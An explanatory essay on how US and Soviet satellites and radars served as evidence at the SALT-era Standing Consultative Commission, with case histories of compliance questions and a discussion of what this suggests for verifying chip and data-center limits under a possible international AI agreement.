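# National technical means as evidence for arms control commissions and for a possible AI commission

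## What are national technical means, and what did arms control commissions do with them?

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own remote instruments, chiefly satellites and radars, for checking whether another state is keeping an arms control agreement. The phrase entered treaty law in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two agreements of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's missile defences to two sites with at most a hundred launchers each, according to *ABM Treaty*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Interim Agreement stopped both sides from building more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

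Neither agreement let one side's inspectors onto the other side's territory. Each government watched from outside and could take any concerns about what it saw to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC).

Researchers who study possible international AI agreements are interested in this arrangement because governments can also observe some AI development from outside. The computers that train the largest models fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Whether such observation could support a similar commission depends on how closely AI hardware resembles missile silos and on how much independent observation contributed to the Cold War commissions' work. Admirers of the arrangement tend to take that contribution for granted. As of December 2026, no AI agreement has a compliance commission.

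### What the phrase covered

The SALT negotiators defined "ABM radar" and "new type" of ICBM in detail, but they never defined NTM. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 book by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says this omission was bound to cause friction. A plain account of the term appears in *Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977), a top-secret report written at the RAND Corporation for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and released by the US government only in 2025. It took NTM to be US and Soviet reconnaissance and intelligence-gathering satellites and "a few large earthbound radar systems".

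Other lists are slightly longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* adds electronic surveillance, and The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* adds aircraft and ground stations, which intercepted, among other things, telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Satellites are central to all the lists. The Congressional Research Service notes that both governments would have run these systems without any treaty because they wanted the intelligence.

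In much of the early discussion, people spoke simply of "national means", although the Soviet Union had proposed "existing national technical means" in November 1961 as a way to police a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests without inspectors. Perry reads the word "technical" as excluding classical espionage by implication, but he calls this an inference. No SALT I text defines espionage, and the United States and the Soviet Union both went on spying. He relied on an informal explanation from the Soviet negotiators in 1970, who said that national means did not include espionage and contrasted observation from space with the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down in 1960.

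The U-2's cameras could make out objects about 70 centimetres across from an altitude of 25 kilometres. By 1970 American GAMBIT satellites were returning pictures of roughly that quality from about 140 kilometres up, so the contrast did not come from a difference in what each could see. Perry suspected that the Soviet side did not know this. The American negotiators had good reason not to tell them, and did not ask what the distinction was based on. At Soviet insistence, the treaty said that each party would use its NTM consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law", which left the Soviet Union room to argue later that a particular instrument fell outside the phrase.

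Both governments had reasons to leave NTM undefined. According to one American explanation, an incomplete list would have cast doubt on every system missing from it, while a complete list would have meant describing sensitive systems to the Soviet Union. American participants also told SIPRI that the Soviet Union would not openly accept US listening posts in third countries and that the United States would accept no definition that excluded them. But the vagueness weakened the treaties' ban on interference with NTM, because an instrument that the other side refused to recognise as NTM lost that protection.

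The AI literature has stretched the phrase a good deal further. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, count as NTM any method that a state can use without the suspected state's approval. That gives them five:

- remote sensing, by satellite or from the air;
- whistleblowers;
- monitoring of energy use;
- analysis of customs data;
- financial intelligence.

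They include electricity-grid data "obtained via espionage" under energy monitoring, although the Soviet negotiators said the term "national technical means" (NTM) excluded espionage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) stays closer to the older usage. It describes NTM as state-owned technologies for checking compliance from a distance, and puts human sources and procurement monitoring under separate headings.

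The narrower sense is more useful here because the treaties protected NTM as a category of instruments. Two governments can promise to leave each other's satellites alone, but it is hard to imagine them promising the same for informants. A treaty that protected NTM in the wide sense would come close to that. Whether evidence counts as NTM matters much less when a government is deciding whether to raise a concern, because the SCC's charter did not specify what kind of evidence a question had to rest on.

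### The commission's tasks

That charter is Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reproduces in full. It gave the SCC seven tasks. The best known is to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Either side could also use the commission to volunteer information to reassure the other, and the two could deal with unintended interference with NTM there. The commission had to agree on procedures for dismantling ABM systems that the treaty did not allow. Its remaining tasks were to consider changes in the strategic situation, amendments to the treaty and further limits on arms.

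A memorandum of December 1972 set up the commission. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy and sent whatever advisers it wanted. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The regulations, which the commissioners signed in May 1973, kept the proceedings private unless both agreed to publish. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner in 1979, told senators that privacy had made the exchanges "rather candid and direct". His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, added that neither commissioner could stop his own government from publishing.

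Much of the SCC's work was routine. In 1974 it completed procedures for dismantling and replacing weapons, and in 1977 it carried out the first five-year review of the ABM Treaty. Buchheim said that handling compliance disputes was only "one of the functions" of the SCC.

Three later treaties set up their own consultative commissions: the Special Verification Commission under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, and the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START of 2010.

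### No judge and no inspectors of its own

None of the four commissions could rule that a party had broken its treaty. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) contrasts them with the many multilateral conventions that create an autonomous organisation to collect data, settle disputes and enforce the rules. The US–Soviet treaties instead created a forum where the two governments could meet, and each government gathered its own information and decided for itself whether the other was complying.

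Soviet secrecy explains much of this. Until 1961 all the major powers had accepted, at least in principle, that only international inspection could enforce disarmament. In practice Moscow treated any broad right of inspection as a licence to spy. Perry reports that during the SALT talks the Soviet side would discuss only a clause that let one party ask to inspect a site and let the owner refuse. Graybeal told the senators that secrecy was a national asset for the Soviet Union, which expected something in return for giving up any significant part of it.

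The INF Treaty and START introduced inspections, but the two governments sent the inspectors, and the commissions still had none. Baker compares this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a standing international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear facilities in states that have promised not to build weapons.

Neither superpower would submit its nuclear forces to a judge. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that two Ohio State University researchers wrote for a mock Senate hearing, describes SALT as an agreement between sovereign powers over whom no impartial judge had compulsory jurisdiction. The SCC had one commissioner from each side and no neutral member, so it could reach a conclusion only if both governments agreed. Article XIII committed the parties to consider each other's questions, but any information they gave in reply was voluntary.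 A government that found the answers unconvincing could change its own forces to offset the suspected gain or, in an extreme case, leave the treaty.

### Monitoring, verification and a compliance question

The people who checked compliance with arms control treaties needed to distinguish monitoring from verification. Graybeal, who had spent fourteen years at the CIA before he joined the arms control agency, explained the difference clearly to the Senate committee. Monitoring means collecting and analysing information about what the other side does, and it is the job of the intelligence agencies. Verification means judging, drawing on that information, whether the other side is complying. Political leaders make that judgement and decide how to respond. Writers on arms control often use "verification" for the whole process.

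A case from 1973 shows the difference between monitoring and verification. Through monitoring, American intelligence found silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at Soviet launch sites. Verification meant determining whether they were new ICBM launchers, which the Interim Agreement banned, and the pictures were not enough to determine that. So the United States raised a compliance question, formally asking the Soviet Union to explain. The Soviet Union replied that the silos housed launch-control facilities, and the United States eventually agreed.

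A compliance question is therefore much less than an accusation. Graybeal underlined the word "ambiguous" when he quoted Article XIII in his prepared statement. A party could raise a matter without believing, let alone proving, that a violation had taken place. The Mershon Center paper similarly argues that the evidence need only be enough to make a government uneasy, and that the reply then becomes evidence too.

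Verification had no need to be perfect either. The American test, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, was whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Mershon Center paper offers some arithmetic in support of optimism. A new weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States had a fair chance of noticing every stage but research. Suppose the chance at each of the other four were only one half. The chance of missing all of them would be

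0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06.

This holds only if the four chances were independent, and they probably were not. A state that can hide a factory is likely to be good at hiding its output, and a satellite failure could leave several stages unobserved at once. Perry worried about such a gap in coverage because the United States had very few spare satellites. The true chance of concealment was therefore probably higher than six in a hundred, though nobody could say by how much.

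### What there would be to watch in AI

Proposals for AI agreements concentrate on hardware. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, and training is the stage in which a model acquires its abilities from data. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Developers install thousands of chips in data centers, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. A data center's IT power is the electricity its computers draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

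A rough calculation connects these terms. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws up to about 700 watts. Ten thousand of them need some 7 megawatts of IT power for the chips alone. If they run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of their top speed, the training compute comes to

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For comparison, Wasil and colleagues put the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at around 10²⁵ operations. A thousand chips could do the same work in a thousand days. The number of chips and the power they draw are physical facts about a site, but training compute also depends on how the owner uses the site and for how long.

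The usual argument for governments to limit advanced AI is that it could help malicious actors or escape its developers' control, and that competition leaves nobody time for caution. States may be willing to slow down only if others do too, so they need some way of knowing that the others have. Wasil and colleagues consider two kinds of violation: data centers that exceed an agreed size or other standard, and training runs that exceed a compute threshold or lack a licence. An agreement could also require each party to report its large data centers. An undeclared data center is one that a party should have reported but did not. Baker argues from the nuclear record that reporting rules have some value even against a dishonest party, because a detailed false report is easier to expose than a failure to report.

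Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that around 1966 American planners stopped trying to limit missiles and turned to launchers, because satellites could count launchers more easily. Limiting chips and data centers has a similar appeal, since they are easier to count than software, which anyone can copy. But as algorithms improve, the same ten thousand chips can train a more capable model a year later, whereas a silo dug in 1972 was still one silo in 1979. Baker therefore expects that any compute threshold would need updating to keep covering the same risks. An AI commission would have to do this regularly, and the work would be closer to the SCC's duty to consider amendments than to its handling of suspicious silos.

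## How did something seen by satellite or radar become a question at the commission?

A satellite picture of a Soviet missile base could lead to a question at the SCC only after officials in Washington had compared it with the treaties and the President had agreed to ask. Buchheim and Graybeal described this process to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 1979. A Defense Department paper sent to President Ford in January 1976 gives a fuller account. When James Connor, a White House official, returned the paper to the national security staff, he reported in *SALT Compliance* (1976) that Ford thought it "may answer responsible critics".

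### From an intelligence finding to the President

Intelligence analysts first checked what they had collected against the text of the two SALT I agreements. They showed the results to only a few policy officials in each department. If the analysis pointed to a possible problem, it went to a working group on compliance that the government had created in early 1973. Its members came from the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the National Security Council staff. The group decided whether the finding raised a compliance question.

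Important matters, and lesser ones on which the working group disagreed, went up to the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials that predated the SALT negotiations. The President made the final decision in every case and chose between the SCC and ordinary diplomatic channels. By 1979 the committees had new names, but the sequence was the same. Buchheim told the senators that neither he nor his staff decided what to raise.

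Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether officials followed any written guidelines. Buchheim replied that it was common sense for the United States not to ask a question that was trivial, would endanger an intelligence source, or would tie up more intelligence resources than the subject was worth. He said the question also had to bear on a term of an existing agreement, because simply asking what the Soviet Union was up to somewhere "would lead to madness". Beyond that, he thought the process was ad hoc and probably should be. Graybeal compared it to chess, saying that officials had to think several moves ahead and look at American programmes before complaining about Soviet ones.

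The United States did not take every suspicious finding to the commission. In October and November 1975 an American early-warning satellite detected several unexplained events in the Soviet Union. The press reported suspicions that they were lasers aimed at American satellites, which the treaties would have forbidden. According to the paper that Connor forwarded, analysts concluded that the satellite had seen large fires at breaks in gas pipelines, and the United States did not raise a question. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a report from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, disputed this explanation, citing measurements of 10 to 1,000 times the energy of a missile launch or a natural fire. In 1979 the State Department still attributed the events to pipeline fires.

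The agencies still followed this procedure in the 1980s, but by then they agreed on much less. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) contains the options paper for the commission's October 1985 session. The agencies had a common position on seven issues, disagreed about how to approach two, and could not settle whether to pursue another seven at all. When the Soviet Union proposed an extra procedure for dismantling submarine missile launchers, the State Department wanted to negotiate, the Pentagon wanted to refuse and the arms control agency wanted to wait. A CIA official described the executive branch as "once again highly fractured". The questions the United States raised in Geneva therefore depended on how these disputes were resolved as well as on what the satellites had seen.

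### Presenting a concern without revealing its source

The first compliance questions went through diplomatic channels. The SCC did not discuss any until January 1975, when the United States called a special session to do so. The commissioners tried to warn each other of a subject in advance, and they could write to each other between sessions. Graybeal recalled that his Soviet counterpart preferred to discuss the most sensitive matters in a very small meeting, with only the deputies and executive secretaries present, although the two sides still exchanged formal statements. A Soviet question went to the top of the American government by priority cable the same day. Graybeal concluded from the replies to his own questions that they went just as high in Moscow.

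The Director of Central Intelligence had a senior officer on the American delegation who advised the commissioner on protecting sources and methods. The need to protect them largely determined how the United States worded its questions. In the case of the SA-5, a Soviet air defense system, American intelligence had picked up signals from a radar. According to the paper that Connor forwarded, the United States told the Soviet side that "information indicated" an SA-5 radar may have been tracking ballistic missiles near the Sary Shagan test range. The statement gave the American conclusion and the location, but not how the Americans had reached that conclusion.

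Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he knew of no case in which secrecy had stopped the United States from raising a question and defending its position. If national security were at stake, he said, the government could always do what it had done in the Cuban missile crisis and "lay the pictures on the table", but it had not yet needed to.

Graybeal was more worried that Soviet officials would use the commission to collect intelligence. A carelessly worded question could show them how the United States had learned something, or how much it had missed. He thought Soviet uncertainty on both points was one of the best deterrents to cheating. A government considering cheating has to weigh the military gain against the political damage of being caught, and the risk of being caught is never zero. Secrecy is also likely to delay a weapons programme and make it more expensive,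 and the weapon may be less reliable because its designers cannot test it as they would like. If the government doesn't know exactly what the other side can see, it cannot confine its cheating to what would go unseen and has to treat every step as a possible exposure.

This was an experienced official's judgement, and he offered no evidence of what Soviet planners believed. He told the senators that he did not profess to understand the Soviet mind. He also assumed that uncertain planners would be cautious. Planners who underrated American satellites would have been more willing to cheat, and a little more openness about American capabilities might have deterred them better.

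Secrecy also caused problems at home. Graybeal wanted the American public to have confidence in the monitoring, but he put the protection of sources first. Six congressional committees received a record of any understanding reached at the SCC, but not the minutes of the interagency meetings at which officials decided what to raise. Muskie complained that the public would sooner believe a specific charge than a general assurance that all was well. The Pentagon officials whose paper Connor forwarded had already conceded in 1976 that the tight restrictions may have fed rumours and had been "somewhat self-defeating". Outsiders could not check for themselves. The American minutes of the June 1974 meetings, catalogued under the Standing Consultative Commission (1974), were classified secret, and the CIA released them only in the 2000s.

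The Soviet Union, if anything, wanted more secrecy. In January 1975 its commissioner complained about American press articles on supposed violations, and in March 1978 the Soviet side objected when the US government published a report on compliance. Buchheim said that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to the same charge in public.

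### Eight American questions and five Soviet ones

Graybeal gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a list of the SALT I compliance issues. The United States had raised eight, which he put in order of their importance to American security:

1. the SA-5 radar;
2. the extra silos of 1973;
3. the size of a new missile, the SS-19;
4. the late dismantling of old ICBM launchers;
5. concealment of weapons activities;
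6. a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula;
7. a net over a silo at a test range;
8. an inaccurate report about dismantled ABM launchers.

The five Soviet issues were about shelters over American Minuteman silos, press leaks about the commission, 177 old American missile launchers, a radar on Shemya Island in Alaska, and the dismantling of an unfinished ABM radar in Montana. A State Department report printed with the hearing adds a sixth, from October 1978. The Soviet Union was concerned that several large American radars could together serve as the base for a nationwide missile defence.

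Graybeal thought only the Minuteman shelters were a legitimate concern. The 177 launchers had belonged to the obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles, and the United States had deactivated all of them by the end of 1966. The government no longer controlled most of the sites. Senator Frank Church of Idaho, the committee's chairman, recalled that emptied Titan silos in his state had been sold and that one had held pesticides. Graybeal's delegation supplied information on the condition of the launchers, and the discussion lapsed in mid-1975. He believed that the Soviet Union had raised the subject partly to keep the number of topics from each side even, and Buchheim agreed that the Soviet side insisted on rough equality. The totals of eight and five are therefore a poor guide to how well either country was complying.

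They are just as poor a guide to what each side could see. Church asked how the Soviet Union could check that the old silos were out of use. Graybeal answered that it had satellites, but could also read county records or send someone to walk up to the site. Buchheim added that Soviet officials would never admit to verifying a treaty by reading *Time* magazine and would insist on national technical means. The United States answered the question about the Montana radar by showing its visitors photographs of the site before and after the work.

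Buchheim wrote in reply to Senator Charles Percy that, for every question the Americans had raised, either the Soviet practice had stopped or later information had removed the concern.

### The extra silos

The unfamiliar silos of 1973 would have broken the Interim Agreement if the Soviet Union had meant them for missiles, and President Nixon raised them with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, when Brezhnev visited Washington that June. The Soviet government answered that the silos were launch-control facilities, which house the crews and equipment that fire the missiles. It added that the United States could confirm this from its own satellite photographs, according to *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a briefing paper that Secretary of State Kissinger (1975) wrote for President Ford.

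The photographs partly supported this explanation. Communication lines ran to the silos, as one would expect at a control centre. But the doors could open quickly, which a missile silo needs and a control room does not, and the old control centres were still standing. The minutes of the National Security Council (1975) for 5 March show Ford's advisers weighing this evidence. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that the Soviet Union had put in tunnels, underground buildings and extensive electronics, which would have been very expensive for a disguise. Carl Duckett of the CIA said that the agency had always believed these were launch-control facilities.

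They worried that the silos could later be converted to hold missiles. William Colby, the CIA's director, said the Soviet Union might be able to strip out a silo and install a missile in about six months. If it built one such silo for every group of launchers, it would have about 150 of them. Senator Henry Jackson, the most prominent critic of the SALT agreements, wanted proof that this would never happen. Colby answered, "We can't prove this." No satellite picture could have proved it, because a picture shows only how a building looks when it is taken, and Jackson was asking how the silos would be used later.

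At the special session in early 1975, the United States said it would be satisfied if the Soviet Union destroyed the old control centres and changed the design of the doors in future. The Soviet side repeated its earlier answer and agreed to no change that a satellite could observe. The United States closed the question in early 1977, on the basis that the Soviet Union was using the silos for launch control, but kept the right to reopen it.

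The Heritage Foundation was not satisfied. It pointed to the silos' "blow-away" doors and to suspension equipment like that of a missile launcher, and it asked whether the Soviet Union had properly dismantled the old control centres. It also said the Soviet Union had been building about 150 of these silos in 1973, but the official papers give that figure as a projection for the whole missile force. Still, the foundation thought it implausible that Moscow would install 150 illegal missiles, because it would know that the United States could not miss them.

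### The SA-5 radar

The ABM Treaty barred both countries from testing air defense radars "in an ABM mode", because a country could otherwise have turned a large anti-aircraft network, which the treaty did not limit, into a missile defence. During Soviet ballistic missile tests in 1973, American intelligence detected a new signal similar to that of the SA-5's radar. By April 1974 it had linked the signal to missiles in flight and during re-entry. By early 1975, according to the paper that Connor forwarded, the American government was reasonably confident that an SA-5 radar was tracking the missiles.

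The activity had a plausible innocent explanation, because a test range needs radars to measure a missile's path and to keep the range safe. In April 1972 the United States had issued a statement of what it would count as testing in an ABM mode, and that statement exempted radars used for these two purposes. At the same meeting of the National Security Council, James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, suggested that operators were probably just switching the radars on whenever a target came past. Colby replied that the pattern was too regular for that, and he called the activity the closest thing to a technical violation that the United States had found. But William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, thought the United States could easily have done something similar.

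The United States had raised the matter a few weeks earlier, in February 1975. The Soviet delegation replied at the next session that it had tested no air defense radar in an ABM mode and that the treaty did not limit the use of other radars for instrumentation. By then the activity had stopped, and American intelligence detected no more of it after late February. In April the United States said it assumed both sides now regarded such use of an operational air defense radar as inconsistent with the treaty, and that it was willing to close the matter. The Soviet side later said the issue had been settled.

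It is less clear why the tests stopped. The timing suggests that the American question had an effect. The Heritage Foundation offered another explanation, that the Soviet Union had already carried out more than a dozen tests and had the information it wanted. Interception could show that the radar had stopped transmitting, but not which explanation was right. Pentagon officials, in the paper Connor forwarded, wrote that the use of this radar was questionable at best, because the Soviet Union had others that could have done the job. Even if it was not a violation, they wrote, it could still be called a circumvention.

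The delay of well over a year between the first signals and the question is also open to criticism. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the government had good reasons to wait until it was sure of its facts. Waiting gave the Soviet Union more time to test, though perhaps not enough to matter. The State Department judged that an SA-5 missile defence would have required much more testing, of a significantly different kind, and large visible changes to the rest of the system. None of those changes had appeared by 1979.

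### The Kamchatka radar

In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where its long-range test missiles come down. American analysts identified it as an ABM radar. The ABM Treaty allowed such radars outside the permitted defence sites only at "current or additionally agreed" test ranges. During the 1972 negotiations, the United States had given the Soviet delegation a list of current test ranges that left out Kamchatka. The delegation neither confirmed nor corrected the list, and said that national technical means would prevent any misunderstanding.

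The remark proved too optimistic. American intelligence could see both the radar and an older type of ABM radar on the peninsula. The older radar suggested that Kamchatka might have been a test range all along, but whether it legally was one depended on what the parties had meant in 1972.

The American commissioner raised the matter on 8 December 1975, about two months after the installation, and received a reply on 19 December. The Soviet Union said that a range with radar instrumentation had existed on Kamchatka when the treaty was signed, and that it was prepared to treat it as a current test range. The United States continued the discussion until the Soviet side acknowledged that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were its only two ABM test ranges. The commission also agreed on how a party could establish new ones. According to the State Department report printed by the Senate Foreign Relations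 Committee, the radar had no strategic significance and the United States had raised it "to set the record straight". The Heritage Foundation objected that the American omission in 1972 had made Soviet evasion easy. The objection is fair, but it applies more to the drafting than to the commission, which in 1975 and afterwards obtained the answer that the negotiators had failed to get.

### A report of 23 launchers and a missed deadline

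The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union to have more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it gave up older launchers in exchange. Under procedures the SCC had worked out in 1974, the Soviet Union had to start dismantling the old launchers when a new submarine left port for sea trials, and finish within four months. Each side reported on its progress on the first day of every session.

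American analysts used to estimate in advance what the Soviet report would contain. In 1975 they expected the Soviet Union to report 6 launchers over the 740 mark, though they noted that one more submarine might have gone to sea. The Soviet Union reported 23 over. Raymond McCrory, who led the CIA's SALT support staff, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this was not a violation, because the dismantling of 34 old launchers had already begun. The analysts then had to check the Soviet figure, and they determined that it was right.

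The columnist Jack Anderson treated the episode as an embarrassment for American intelligence, and in a sense it was. The analysts had undercounted by 17 launchers, and they learned this from the Soviet Union. But they could check the Soviet figure against their own information.

Correction worked in the other direction too. The Soviet Union reported that it had dismantled its surplus ABM launchers at a test range according to the agreed procedures, but American intelligence found that several did not meet the detailed requirements. The launchers were already out of service, so the error had no military importance, but the United States raised it because it wanted future reports to be accurate.

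By early 1976 the Soviet Union had 51 old launchers to dismantle, and American officials could see that it would miss the deadline for many of them. They decided to raise the matter, but before they could, the Soviet side acknowledged that it had not finished work on 41 launchers and gave technical reasons. It promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then.

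The State Department reported that the Soviet Union had met both conditions, but Anderson wrote that American intelligence had found the work unfinished until October. The published testimony does not resolve this conflict, partly because the executive branch removed passages from it. The two accounts may differ partly over what counted as finished, since the State Department acknowledged minor procedural discrepancies at some sites but maintained that none of the launchers could fire a missile or return to service quickly. American intelligence was still watching that autumn, and on 29 October George Bush, then the CIA's director, sent the chairman of the Verification Panel the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976).

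Graybeal called the missed deadline the only violation he knew of. The procedures were legally binding, and the Soviet Union had not kept to them. McCrory insisted on distinguishing the procedures from the Interim Agreement itself, because he had no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. Muskie was unconvinced and asked whether breaking the procedures was at least a technical breach of the agreement, since they existed to carry it out. McCrory replied that he was not a lawyer.

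American satellites plausibly prompted the Soviet admission, since the Soviets had little reason to hide a delay that the United States could see for itself. But Howard Stoertz, the national intelligence officer for strategic affairs, told the senators only that the admission must have been difficult and must have had approval from the highest level.

### Did the government excuse violations?

Melvin Laird, who was Secretary of Defense when the two countries signed SALT I, accused the Soviet Union in *Reader's Digest* of repeated, flagrant and even contemptuous violations. Graybeal thought that Laird had "stretched the facts considerably". The Heritage Foundation made a more careful argument. It accepted that much of the Soviet conduct was within the letter of the agreements, but thought Washington was too absorbed in legal detail to see that the Soviet Union exploited every loose clause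 as far as it could and stopped only when it had little to lose by stopping. The foundation wanted the burden of proof to fall on whichever party was concealing something.

Critics also had grounds to suspect the government's motives. In his briefing paper Kissinger warned Ford that Jackson would use the compliance issues against the Vladivostok accord, the outline for SALT II that Ford and Brezhnev had agreed in 1974. He also drafted talking points in which Ford would tell officials to speak to Congress in a way that gave Jackson no chance to do this. In 1979 Senator John Glenn feared that an administration spending millions of dollars to promote SALT II would be reluctant to report violations soon after the Senate approved it. Graybeal disagreed, saying that an unanswered question would fester and do the agreement more harm than one raised early.

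The secret record counts against the charge of a cover-up. Kissinger told the President in a top-secret paper that there was no evidence of Soviet violations, which was also what officials were saying in public. At the National Security Council, Schlesinger, Colby and Brown also took the innocent explanations seriously. Schlesinger thought that verification had problems but that the United States could handle them.

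The government and its more careful critics disagreed less than their public quarrel suggested. Pentagon officials, in the paper Connor forwarded, called both the SA-5 tests and the SS-19 missile "circumvention", which was about as harsh a word as the Heritage Foundation could have wanted. The two sides disagreed about whether it was enough that the SA-5 tests had stopped. The officials thought it was, because the United States had raised the issue before the activity could affect the military balance. The foundation thought the Soviet Union had already learned what it wanted to know by the time the tests ended.

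## What did the parties agree to leave visible to each other?

American satellites could photograph Soviet missile bases without permission, but what they could record depended partly on the Soviet Union, which could have covered its construction sites or encrypted its missile test data. Perry wrote that, apart from imagery, American NTM ultimately relied on Soviet cooperation, because the United States could intercept only the signals that the Soviet Union left open. The photographs also depended on the Soviet Union not interfering with the satellites.

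The SALT I agreements made part of this restraint a legal duty. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that SALT I had brought three benefits for monitoring: the SCC, a promise not to interfere with the other side's NTM, and a promise not to use deliberate concealment to prevent those means from checking an activity.

### Article XII of the ABM Treaty

Both promises appear in Article XII of the ABM Treaty. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reproduced the article's three short paragraphs in 2010 while urging the Senate to approve New START.

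Under the first paragraph, each party was to use the NTM "at its disposal" to check compliance, in keeping with international law. Although worded like a duty, the provision mainly gave each party permission to monitor the other. Twelve years after shooting down an American spy plane, the Soviet Union accepted in a treaty that the United States would go on watching it from outside.

The second paragraph forbade each party to interfere with the other's NTM, as long as they were "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". It did not restrict weapons themselves. The State Department explained in its July 1979 report that either country could develop anti-satellite weapons but could not use them against the other's NTM.

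Perry thought the Soviet Union could not stop American satellites from passing overhead without being obvious about it, and that doing so would have meant openly abandoning détente. He worried more about interference that nobody could trace. If a satellite seemed to fail from natural causes, the United States would have no clear breach to protest, while the Soviet Union might use the gap in coverage to deploy new weapons. Perry considered this unlikely but alarming. The ban was therefore clearest for an open attack, which would have caused a crisis with or without a treaty. For ambiguous cases, the SCC's power to discuss unintended interference was probably more useful, since a government could ask about a strange failure without accusing anyone.

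The third paragraph banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". This wording left room for dispute over both the purpose and the effect of a measure. Because the ban covered only concealment that impeded verification, a party could still hide anything the treaty did not limit. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two countries never specified which activities might impede NTM.

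They also agreed that neither party had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a factory that had always assembled missiles indoors could continue to do so. The treaty did not list the exempt practices. This exception favoured whichever country already hid more. Perry reported that Soviet concealment had increased after 1968, while the two governments were preparing and negotiating the agreements, and some of that increase may have counted as current practice by the time they signed.

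Article V of the Interim Agreement contains the same provisions, as the text published by the National Academies shows. This mattered because most arguments about concealment concerned offensive missiles.

### Limits that satellites could check

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic delivery vehicles, meaning the missiles and bombers themselves. The Soviet Union turned it down, objecting to the extensive inspections on its territory that a freeze would require. Graybeal suspected that it also disliked negotiating while it had far fewer such weapons. Two years later American planners were concentrating on launchers, because limits on them could be verified without inspectors.

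Silos are easier for satellites to spot than missiles, which can sit in a warehouse or travel by rail under a cover. A silo stays in place, and digging it disturbs a good deal of ground over many months. The early American CORONA satellites could at best make out objects about eight metres across, but according to Perry, two successful missions in 1960 were enough to show that Soviet claims of missile superiority were unfounded.

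Counting missiles remained difficult long afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States estimated Soviet missile production before START by watching the factories with satellites. But the satellites were not always overhead, and at a busy plant analysts struggled to tell which vehicles carried missiles covered by a treaty. START solved the problem by letting each country station inspectors, with scales and other measuring devices, at the gates of the other's plants that assembled mobile ICBMs.

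A limit that satellites can check may not cover everything the negotiators care about. In SALT I the United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing its light ICBMs with heavy ones. It could not get agreement on a maximum volume for a light missile, so it settled for a rule that silo dimensions would not increase significantly. Graybeal told the senators that this rule kept the very large SS-9 out of silos built for the smaller SS-11. The rule did not stop the Soviet Union from fitting in a missile of intermediate size, such as the SS-19, and he said that nobody should have expected it to.

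SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, went beyond requiring them to leave things uncovered and also constrained how they designed some weapons. If the treaty set different limits for similar weapons, such as bombers with and without nuclear cruise missiles, those weapons had to have "externally observable differences" that NTM could detect.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no provisions for keeping weapons visible. It limited each country to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on the last day of 2012, but did not define a deployed warhead. Each government declared its own total, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that neither could confirm the other's figure. Their satellites were much better than those of 1972, but the treaty did not limit anything that a satellite could count.

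### Nets and shelters

During 1974 the Soviet Union substantially increased its concealment of work on strategic weapons. According to the State Department's 1979 report, none of this prevented the United States from checking compliance, but officials feared that it might if the trend continued. They raised the issue with the Soviet side, and in early 1975 American analysts concluded that the concealment was no longer expanding, though the report does not describe a reduction. Because existing practices were exempt, the United States could object more easily to an increase in concealment than to its overall level.

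Perry was less reassured in 1977. He described Soviet concealment as even more widespread after 1972 than before, and inferred that the Soviet Union by then had a good idea of what American satellites could see. His view and the State Department's are compatible if concealment rose in the early 1970s and then levelled off, but neither source gives figures that would show whether it did.

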